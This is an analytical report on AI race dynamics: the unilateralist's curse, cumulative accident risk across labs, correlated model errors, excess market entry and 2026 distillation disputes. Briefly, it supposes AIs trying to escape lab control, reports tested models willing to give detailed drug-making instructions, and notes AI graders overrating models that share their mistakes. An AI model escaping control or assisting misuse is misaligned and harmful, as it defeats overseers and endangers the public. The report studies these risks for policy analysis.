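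An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking how good the step would be if its estimate were the highest. Suppose the true values of possible steps vary around zero as much as the errors do. According to Bostrom and colleagues, four actors then do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1. This cuts the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from 50 to 9 percent, but lowers the chance for a step worth +1 only from nearly 100 to 94 percent.

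Finally, the actors can leave the decision to the group. If five actors each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong and they follow a majority vote, they take the harmful step less than 1 percent of the time. American microbiologists decided as a group in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until a conference the next year agreed on guidelines.

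An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, examines how far actors can get without talking to each other. If nobody else has published a risky paper, perhaps they all think it harmful, which is a reason to hold back. But if everyone held back for this reason, their silence would reveal nothing. In equilibrium, researchers who think the paper is good therefore publish it only some of the time. With 15 researchers who each judge correctly 75 percent of the time, that is about 15 percent of the time. The essay's formulas give these results when good and harmful papers are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad:

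| Rule | A harmful paper appears | A good paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

A rule that nobody may act without everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. If each of five actors independently blocks a good step 10 percent of the time, the step fails 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A safety agreement that needed the consent of all nine contenders of late 2026 would have the same weakness.

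Deferring to the group can also prevent good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that dissenters already face enough pressure to conform, and that a principle of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than harmful ones.

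Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the race model with Bostrom, thinks that institutions often limit the curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects and should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three categories. The objection from history is also weaker for AI, because a society must survive a harmful experiment to learn from it.

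Labs in a race are biased judges of the common good, however, which can make the problem worse. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an actor that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has more reason to go first when a catastrophe would be worse. Suppose a lab thinks its own AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. Going first then seems to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, and that reduction matters more if the disaster is worse. Two labs can both reason this way, though at most one can be right that it is safer.

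### How accidents add up

An accident can happen even when the decision to go ahead was reasonable. Here p is the chance that a lab's own system causes a disaster over the whole period in which such systems are dangerous, so a risk of 1 percent a year becomes nearly 10 percent over ten years. A tenth lab adds 3.9 percentage points to the total risk if p is 10 percent, and 0.9 points if p is 1 percent.

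The same arithmetic applies to Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each lab. Three labs at the calibrated pace have a combined 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or 37 percent each. A fourth lab at the same pace would raise the combined chance to 84 percent, even if the other labs did not speed up.

Safety researchers sometimes describe each new AGI as a ball drawn from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous systems. In a discussion of the essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, one commenter argued that more projects mean more draws, even if the projects don't race. They also argued that a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. If a safe AGI can't stop a dangerous one that arrives three months later, building the safe one first helps little.

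The formula treats the draws as independent, but people learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, rejects the formula as a naive model of the risk from several AI systems at one developer, partly because the developer could react to a failed attempt before the next one.

Labs could learn from one another in the same way. Suppose ten labs reach a dangerous stage one after another. At each lab, the AI has a 20 percent chance of trying to escape control, and half of such attempts succeed, so p is again 10 percent. If the first failed attempt led every later lab to fix the problem, the total risk would be 45 percent instead of 65 percent. But for that to happen, the lab would have to recognise the near miss and tell its competitors.

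### How independent the labs are

Labs that use the same methods may fail for the same reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that shared models, infrastructure or operating conditions can cause several failures at once without one failure causing another. In Polborn's model, the extreme case, only the most reckless lab's choice matters.

The table shows the total risk when p is 10 percent. In the middle column, half of each lab's risk comes from a flaw in a design all the labs share, and half from how the lab runs its own system.

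| Labs | Independent failures | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |

A lab that copies another's system is like the second lab in the middle column. It adds a new operator but not a new design, so it raises the risk by about 5 points, compared with 9 for a lab with an independent design. The copying lab could raise the risk by more if it has weaker security or less experience than the original developer.

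Decisions can be correlated too, because labs that hire from the same pool and read the same research may all misjudge a step in the same way. This weakens the unilateralist's curse, since an extra lab is less likely to be the only optimist, but it also makes majority voting a weaker remedy. If five labs are each wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong less than 1 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time when they all make the same errors.

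Tests of language models show that their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

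A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Because the figure covers only those questions, it does not show how often both models get the same question wrong.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure that includes both. They scored shared errors among 38 models on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. To estimate how similarly two models produce text, they compressed the models' answers to open-ended questions together, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed this way. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar scored 0.086. Similarity in what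 the answers meant made almost no difference.

Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors than chance would produce, so having different developers does not guarantee independence. But wrong exam answers are only indirect evidence about catastrophic accidents, which also depend on a lab's security, staff and management.

Correlation reduces risk only if a single failure is enough for a disaster, and it increases risk when several protections would all have to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, it is 10 percent. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI behave as intended and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail under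 the same conditions. A lab that relies on several of these techniques may therefore have a higher p than it thinks, and so may every other lab that uses the same ones.

### Rivals as inspectors

Having several labs can also lower p. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. With a single project, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

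In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in simulated scenarios. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but three of OpenAI's were more willing than its o3 model to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

To see how much inspection could help, suppose each lab's system has a 10 percent chance of having a flaw that would cause a disaster, and each rival has a 20 percent chance of finding that flaw in time.

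| Labs | No inspection | Inspectors with independent blind spots | Inspectors with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 13% | 57% |

If the inspectors are independent, total risk is highest with four or five labs and then falls, but it takes twelve labs to bring it below the risk with one lab. That reduction would also require every lab to let all its rivals inspect its systems before they became dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models, but those models were already public.

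Using AI inspectors would probably move the results towards the last column. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model marks wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes itself, and so overrates models less accurate than itself.

Several labs may also try different approaches to safety, and one success could help all of them. In the discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a reply to the urn argument said that "one good apple saves the bunch", because a single responsible lab could find and share a general method for making AI safe, or produce convincing evidence that standard training is dangerous. The commenter who made the urn argument thought sharing such a method would have a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The commenter gave convincing evidence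 only a 30 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk.

Dung and Mai argue that a technique that fails under different conditions from the others can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails when the others do. By the same reasoning, a lab with an unusual approach to safety is more useful to other labs than one that repeats their methods, even though its accidents are also more independent of theirs. A single lab could try several approaches, although the system it chose to build would still be a single point of failure. Independent testers could also look for flaws in every lab's models without building dangerous systems themselves.

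## Whether a profitable race attracts too many entrants

In the race models, the number of labs is given. In a market that anyone can join, profit determines the number of firms, because firms keep entering until the next one would not cover its costs. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) showed that this often produces too many firms, though economists had long presumed that it produces roughly the right number. *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare* (Suzumura and Kiyono, 1987) reached the same conclusion, which economists call the excess entry theorem.

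### Why too many firms enter

In the theorem, each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter, for example to build a factory or train a model. All firms are equally efficient and sell the same product. The theorem requires three conditions:

- total sales rise when another firm enters
- each existing firm then sells less
- the price is higher than the cost of producing one more unit.

The second condition describes business stealing, the part of an entrant's gain that comes from existing firms and adds nothing to the total. The best number of firms here is the one that maximises total surplus, meaning users' gains plus firms' profits. One more firm changes total surplus by about

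π + n × (p − c) × Δq,

where π is the entrant's profit, p − c is the margin between price and unit cost, and Δq is the change in each existing firm's sales. Because Δq is negative, an entrant that only breaks even reduces total surplus. Firms keep entering until π is zero, which is past the best number. If the price equalled the unit cost, the lost sales would have earned nothing and the problem would disappear.

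Mankiw and Whinston compare the number of firms under free entry with the number a government would choose if it could limit entry but not control prices. Suzumura and Kiyono find that free entry produces too many firms even compared with the number a government would choose if it could do both.

### Seven firms where three would be best

Suppose firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold. Let A be the highest price anyone would pay minus the unit cost. Each of n firms then sells A/(n + 1) units at a margin of A/(n + 1), so it earns A²/(n + 1)² before its fixed cost. Firms enter until

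(n + 1)² = A²/F.

Total surplus is (A²/2) × (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) − nF, which is highest when

(n + 1)³ = A²/F.

With A = 8 and F = 1, A²/F is 64, so seven firms enter although three would be best.

| Firms | Users' gains | Firms' combined profits | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 3.9 | 26.1 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 24.5 |

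The seventh firm sells one unit, but 0.86 of that replaces sales by the other six. The remaining 0.14 adds only about 0.15 to total surplus, before subtracting the firm's fixed cost of 1.

Users would still prefer seven firms to three, because they gain 6.5 from lower prices, but the firms lose 9. The conclusion that seven is too many therefore depends on counting a dollar of company profit as equal to a dollar saved by users.

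Counting the excess firms also overstates the damage. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that 13 firms enter when five would be best, and 26 when eight would be best. The loss is 5.2 percent of the market's potential surplus in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second, compared with 7.8 percent in the seven-firm example. The loss approaches zero as fixed costs do, provided that competition among many firms pushes the price down to cost.

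Free entry can also produce too few firms, but under the theorem's conditions the shortfall is at most one firm. For example, if a second firm's entry would start a price war that wiped out all profit, that firm would stay out because it could not recover its fixed cost, and users would be left with a monopoly.

### Harm and benefits to outsiders

The theorem ignores effects on people outside the market, but they are easy to add. If each entrant also does harm H to others, the best number solves

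(n + 1)³ = A²/(F + H).

When the harm H is 1.37F, the best number of firms in the example falls from three to two. Because the number of firms must be whole, two is best for any harm between about 0.56F and 3.44F. Seven firms still enter, because none of them bears the harm.

If entrants bring outside benefits instead, the best number of firms rises. Seven would be the best number only if each firm brought benefits of 0.875F. This equals the loss from business stealing when there are seven firms, since each entrant reduces the sales of each of the seven by an eighth of a unit, at a margin of 1.

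A licence fee could correct the number of entrants. In the example, a fee of 3F would reduce it to three, and a fee of about 6.1F to two. Kim (1997), in *Inefficiency of subgame optimal entry regulation*, warns that under this kind of regulation an existing firm may act strategically to influence the government's decision, which in Kim's model makes the final outcome worse for society.

### Variety and the evidence from radio

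An entrant that sells something different gives users more choice, and it usually can't charge them for the full value of that choice. Mankiw and Whinston show that this benefit counteracts business stealing and that either effect can be larger. In a standard model by the economist Michael Spence, the benefit of variety is always larger and too few firms enter, but other assumptions about demand or competition reverse his result.

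Local radio is a good place to measure the balance because a station costs the same to run however many people listen. Berry and Waldfogel (1996), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, studied 135 American metropolitan markets. They estimated that, compared with the best number of stations, free entry cost stations and advertisers 40 percent of the industry's revenue. In the version published in 1999, they put the loss at 45 percent.

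Neither figure includes what listeners gain, because they pay nothing for the programmes. Advertisers paid 4.5 cents per listener per hour. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that the number of stations would have been right if extra programming was worth about 14 cents an hour to each listener, a little over three times what advertisers paid.

The estimate also depends on how different the stations are. The published study assumed that all stations were equally different from one another, and its results implied that there were four times as many as there should be. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015), in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, allowed for formats such as rock and found about twice as many as there should be. They found that a planner maximising the gains of stations and advertisers would close 50 to 60 percent of the stations in most formats. When they included listeners'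 gains, using several plausible values, they concluded that there were probably still too many stations.

The evidence from radio therefore supports the theorem, but a more realistic treatment of variety halved the estimated excess. A similar study of AI would need to estimate how many of a new lab's customers would otherwise have used a rival's model, and how much worse that model would have been for them.

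### Spillovers, suppliers and shared owners

Research that rivals can learn from is another benefit that an entrant can't fully charge for. In the seven-firm example, one more firm would increase total surplus if its discoveries cut every firm's unit cost by more than a ninth of the margin between price and cost. This assumes that the firm makes the discoveries at no cost beyond that of entry.

The result is less clear when firms choose how much research to do. Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura (1991), in *Symmetric Cournot Oligopoly and Economic Welfare*, find that too many firms still enter when they can invest in cutting their costs. Wang, Chao and Lee (2015), in *R&D and Social Inefficiency of Entry*, find the same when knowledge spills over between firms, as do Mukherjee and Wang, in *The Winner Curse and Social Inefficiency*, for a research tournament. In some other models, large spillovers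 remove the excess. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, show that too few firms enter whenever a newcomer leads its rivals to produce more, as could happen with very strong spillovers.

Ghosh and Morita showed in 2007 that a supplier with market power can also reverse the theorem, so that too few firms enter. Hu, Masuyama and Mizuno (2026) explain in *Free Entry with Upstream Corporate Social Responsibility* that this happens because entrants ignore the supplier's gain from the extra input they buy.

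Suppose a single supplier with no costs of its own sells the firms in the example an essential input at half of A per unit. Three firms then enter instead of seven, and the best number is about 3.4. The supplier's power does more to remove the excess of firms than to create a shortage, which in this example stays below half a firm however large the market.

Even this result depends on how the supplier sets its price. Mukherjee shows in *Excessive entry in a bilateral oligopoly* that, under a different model of bargaining, too many firms enter unless the cost of entry is very high. Hu and colleagues find that excessive entry can also return if the supplier cares enough about consumers to keep its price down.

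Finally, investors may own shares in several rivals and so not want them to take customers from each other. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry*, find that such overlapping ownership usually reduces entry so much that too few firms enter. If the same investors financed most AI labs, they would have less reason to back a newcomer that would mainly take customers from those labs.

### Rushing to deploy or waiting for a rival

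Firms already in the race also choose when to release their systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early or too late. In its model, two firms can each deploy an AI system now or in the next period.

1. Each system may be unsafe, and the more similar the two are, the more likely it is that both are safe or both unsafe.
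2. A safe system earns a profit in every period. An unsafe one costs its owner a liability, and the owner then withdraws it.
3. A firm that waits can test its own system, though the test may miss a flaw. It also sees whether a rival that went first had an accident.
4. A firm that goes first with a safe system keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

The table applies their formulas to two systems that are either both safe or both unsafe. The whole market is worth 100 per period, the liability is also 100, and a firm that deploys first keeps 70 percent of the market. Firms that deploy together share profits and liability equally.

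| | 53% chance that the systems are unsafe, perfect test | 64% chance that the systems are unsafe, test misses 30% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now: each expects | 20.5 | 4.0 |
| One deploys now: it expects | 26.9 | −2.8 |
| One deploys now: the other expects | 14.1 | 10.8 |
| Both wait: each expects | 23.5 | 1.7 |

With the perfect test, each firm does better by deploying now, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 20.5 instead of 23.5. With the weaker test, each firm does better by waiting. Each would like its rival to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe, but neither does, so both get 1.7 instead of 4.0.

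Choi and colleagues call the second problem insufficient entry, but they judge it mainly by the firms' combined profits. In the table's second case, waiting is bad for society only if the harm from an unsafe system is less than about 1.15 times the benefit of a safe one in one period. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm is very large and both periods count equally, society is better off when neither firm deploys early. Rushing is therefore the main worry for catastrophic risks.

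The model always has two firms, so it does not show how many labs there should be. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before the system does further harm, which a firm could not do with an AI that had escaped control.

Firms are more likely to rush as their systems become more alike and as the advantage of going first grows. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such support would make going first less valuable, but it could also attract more firms by making entry cheaper.

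### Is there too much entry into frontier AI?

For AI, F is the cost of becoming a competitor, including the training runs that each lab repeats for itself. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that only a few firms pay the enormous cost of training the best models, while others can match those models about six months later for a fraction of the price. They cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training one of its models.

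Training bills like this are measured, but F also includes staff, chips and failed experiments. Much of this spending appears in company accounts. It is harder to know how much of it is duplication, because two labs that try different methods may both learn something useful. Leakage lowers F for the firms that benefit from it, so more of them enter, but each duplicates less spending.

Low prices are the most visible benefit of entry. Goldstein and Salib note that many of the cheaper models are free, and anyone can look up what the others cost. But the effect of one more lab on those prices has to be estimated. Total surplus already includes users' gains from low prices, so those gains are not an extra argument against the theorem. In the example, three firms are best even after counting what users would save if the other four entered.

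Chip suppliers' profits are also partly measured, since publicly listed companies must publish their results. These profits count as a benefit of entry only if the new lab leads suppliers to sell more chips. When chips are so scarce that labs must outbid one another, the supplier's extra profit is largely a cost to other labs, and the case for the reversal that Ghosh and Morita found is much weaker.

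Labs also compete to reach AGI, and business stealing may be stronger in that contest than in the market for current models. In a Tullock contest with a fixed prize of 100, a decisiveness of 1 and an entry cost of 4, five labs enter. Together they spend 80 on the contest and 20 on entry, which uses up the whole prize. A single lab could have won the prize for little more than 4. The other four would be useful only if they brought AGI sooner or made it better, and its arriving sooner may be harmful.

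Shared catastrophic risk is the least certain part of the calculation and could outweigh the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that F is $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A lab that raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would do $100 billion of expected harm, or 2F, enough to lower the best number of labs in the example from three to two. A lab that lowered the chance by 0.04 points would provide nearly all the outside benefits needed to justify seven.

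Nobody can estimate one lab's effect on catastrophic risk that precisely. At the assumed costs, the race models' results for a tenth lab range from a harm of 4F in the simple pool model to a benefit of 10F in Polborn's example. These results come from invented or loosely calibrated numbers, so even whether a tenth lab does harm or good is a guess.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI has too many entrants. The theorem and the radio studies make it plausible that labs duplicate one another's work, but variety and spillovers could offset that duplication. The case for fewer labs is strongest for contenders, because they pay the highest fixed costs and could add to the risk of catastrophe. It is weakest for distant followers, which spend much less and don't change what the leaders do.

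## How theft, copying and imitation turn followers into contenders

Leakage is the spread of a developer's capability to others through theft, copying, staff moves, publication or imitation. It makes joining the race cheaper, but whether a newcomer stays in depends on what has leaked.

### A gain in level and a gain in rate

A follower can gain in level, which means a better model today, or in rate, which means faster progress from now on. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and advances at half the leader's pace. The table shows the lead in months of the leader's progress.

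| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaks | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| The follower gets a copy of the leader's current model | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| The follower doubles its own pace | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The copy closes the whole gap, but within a year the follower is as far behind as it was before. Doubling its pace never closes the gap, but it keeps the follower in the race until the end. A follower therefore needs a faster rate of progress to remain a contender, unless the race ends soon after the copy or it can copy each new model as it appears.

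Once models speed up research, as they do in Gan's formula, a developer that obtains a more capable model also progresses faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) expects this effect to favour the leaders, who can run more copies of their best models on research.

The fictional scenario *AI 2027* has a similar pattern, as a commenter points out in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). China's best lab is about six months behind in mid-2026 and then steals a leading American model. A shortage of computing power then slows the lab's progress, leaving it two months behind.

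### What each channel passes on

| Channel | What the follower gets | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | a finished model | level |
| Stolen algorithms | methods that get more out of each chip | rate, until the leader's methods improve |
| Departing staff | methods, and the skill to invent more | rate |
| Distillation | some of another model's abilities | level |
| Published research | methods that the leader can use too | rate, for everyone |
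| Open weights | a finished model that anyone can download | level |
| Knowing that something can be done | a reason to try it | time saved once |

Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it or train it further, but can't learn from them how to make its successor. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against theft by a state.

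The best-documented theft from an AI developer was of methods rather than model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. Such knowledge could speed up a developer's progress for years, but only if the developer had many chips to use it on. Neither Chinese company is among the nine contenders of late 2026.

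Departing staff can give a competitor more than documents can, because they can also solve new problems. But staff move to leading labs as well as away from them. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, which has much less computing power, while many others have left universities for the richest labs. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

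Publication helps leaders as well as followers. DeepSeek has published methods that save computing power, and its richer rivals can use them. Some methods, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, save more computing power in larger training runs, so they help the leaders most.

Open weights help newcomers catch up with the followers but not with the leaders, who keep their best models closed. On July 27, 2026, Moonshot posted the weights of its Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country. Downloading K3 saves a company years of work but gives it no lead over others that download it.

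Just knowing that a method works can be valuable. Suppose a project costs $100 million, would earn $400 million if it succeeded, and has a 20 percent chance of success. A lab would expect to earn $80 million, less than the cost, so it would not start. If a rival then succeeds with the same idea, the lab might raise its estimate of its own chance to 60 percent and expect to earn $240 million, even though it has learned nothing about how the rival did it.

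### The distillation cases of 2026

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The 2026 dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly used fake accounts to distill American models, in violation of the owners' terms of service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

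| Lab | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |

Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A follower that can do this repeatedly improves each time the leader releases a model.

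The amount a company copies does not predict whether it becomes a contender. MiniMax had about four fifths of the exchanges with Claude but is not among the nine contenders. DeepSeek is one of them, with less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.2 billion tokens. That could improve particular skills, but it is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's general ability.

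American officials had long attributed China's progress to distillation, and they escalated their accusations after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts objected that the government had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation by saying the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the public release of Fable and the release of K3.

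This reply is weaker than it looks. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counts 37 days between the two launches. Neither interval is long enough to train a frontier model from scratch, but a developer can add distilled data in the last stage of training. The short interval limits how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable, but it doesn't show that Moonshot took nothing.

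On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The six companies include all four Chinese contenders and two companies that are not contenders.

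Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The three agencies say that DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after the first version of R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain some of the mismatch. But the later American models cannot have contributed to the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

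OpenAI made its own accusation on September 30. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company noticed suspicious activity on July 1 and counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. It stopped the operation on July 28, by which time there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this, and it was unsure whether all the activity was connected. The busiest days came after K3's release, so most of this copying could only have helped a later model.

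China rejected the accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance.

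Large-scale distillation probably took place, since Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all describe similar campaigns and the ministry defended the practice. How much it helped is far less certain, because Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers but can't see how much they improved a competitor's model. Both American companies also compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China.

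### What a copy leaves out

A distilled model is usually less capable than its teacher, and smaller copies lose more ability. Epoch AI gives results for DeepSeek's R1 and for smaller models distilled from it. Size here means the number of parameters a model uses at once. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
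| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium copy scores almost as well as R1 on MATH but nearly a third lower on GPQA. A lab could therefore make a copy look much closer to the original than it is by choosing favorable benchmarks. Distillers also need access to the model they want to copy, and the leaders can keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.

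A follower that copies a leading model's answers still has to do its own engineering. To reason well on many kinds of task, a model generally has to learn by trial and error on a large scale, so the follower must build practice tasks and run that training itself. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They would need far fewer experiments if they could simply copy the leaders' methods. Even a follower that knew a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

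Chips limit followers the most. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Distillation also requires chips, as Anthropic points out, so a shortage limits copying as well as original work.

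### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates from autumn 2026 put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, gave that figure in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). On Epoch AI's capability index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed six months earlier, on April 23. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

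Other figures make the gap look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and a Stanford report put it at 2.7 percent earlier in the year. These figures are compatible with a six-month lag, because a small difference in score can take a long time to make up.

Comparing release dates can also understate the gap between leaders and followers. In a forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6 had matched a Claude model released two months earlier. Another replied that Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally, and put the true gap at about six months.

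The lag also varies between abilities. Anthropic has warned that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos in hacking, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A follower that is six months behind overall can be nearly level with the leader in an ability that matters for security.

Open-weight models lag about as far behind, since the strongest of them are Chinese. Estimates differ on whether this lag is shrinking. In April, Epoch AI found it roughly constant, whereas SemiAnalysis estimates that it is halving with each generation.

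### How much of their progress is copied

Independent researchers give rough judgements of how much distillation helps followers, rather than percentages. One Epoch AI author tentatively estimates that it lets a follower match a leader's general abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. If the saving were fourfold, a tenfold disadvantage in chips would shrink to 2.5-fold. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill, such as school mathematics.

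Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks that distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington believe, and that stopping it would slow that progress but not end it. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company trained it, and considers Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating agents homegrown. In Osmonbekov (2026), *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, the analyst Brendan Burke points to ways of handling long texts with less computation. He says Chinese labs cut the complexity of one central calculation by a factor of ten because they had too few chips to do it the usual way.

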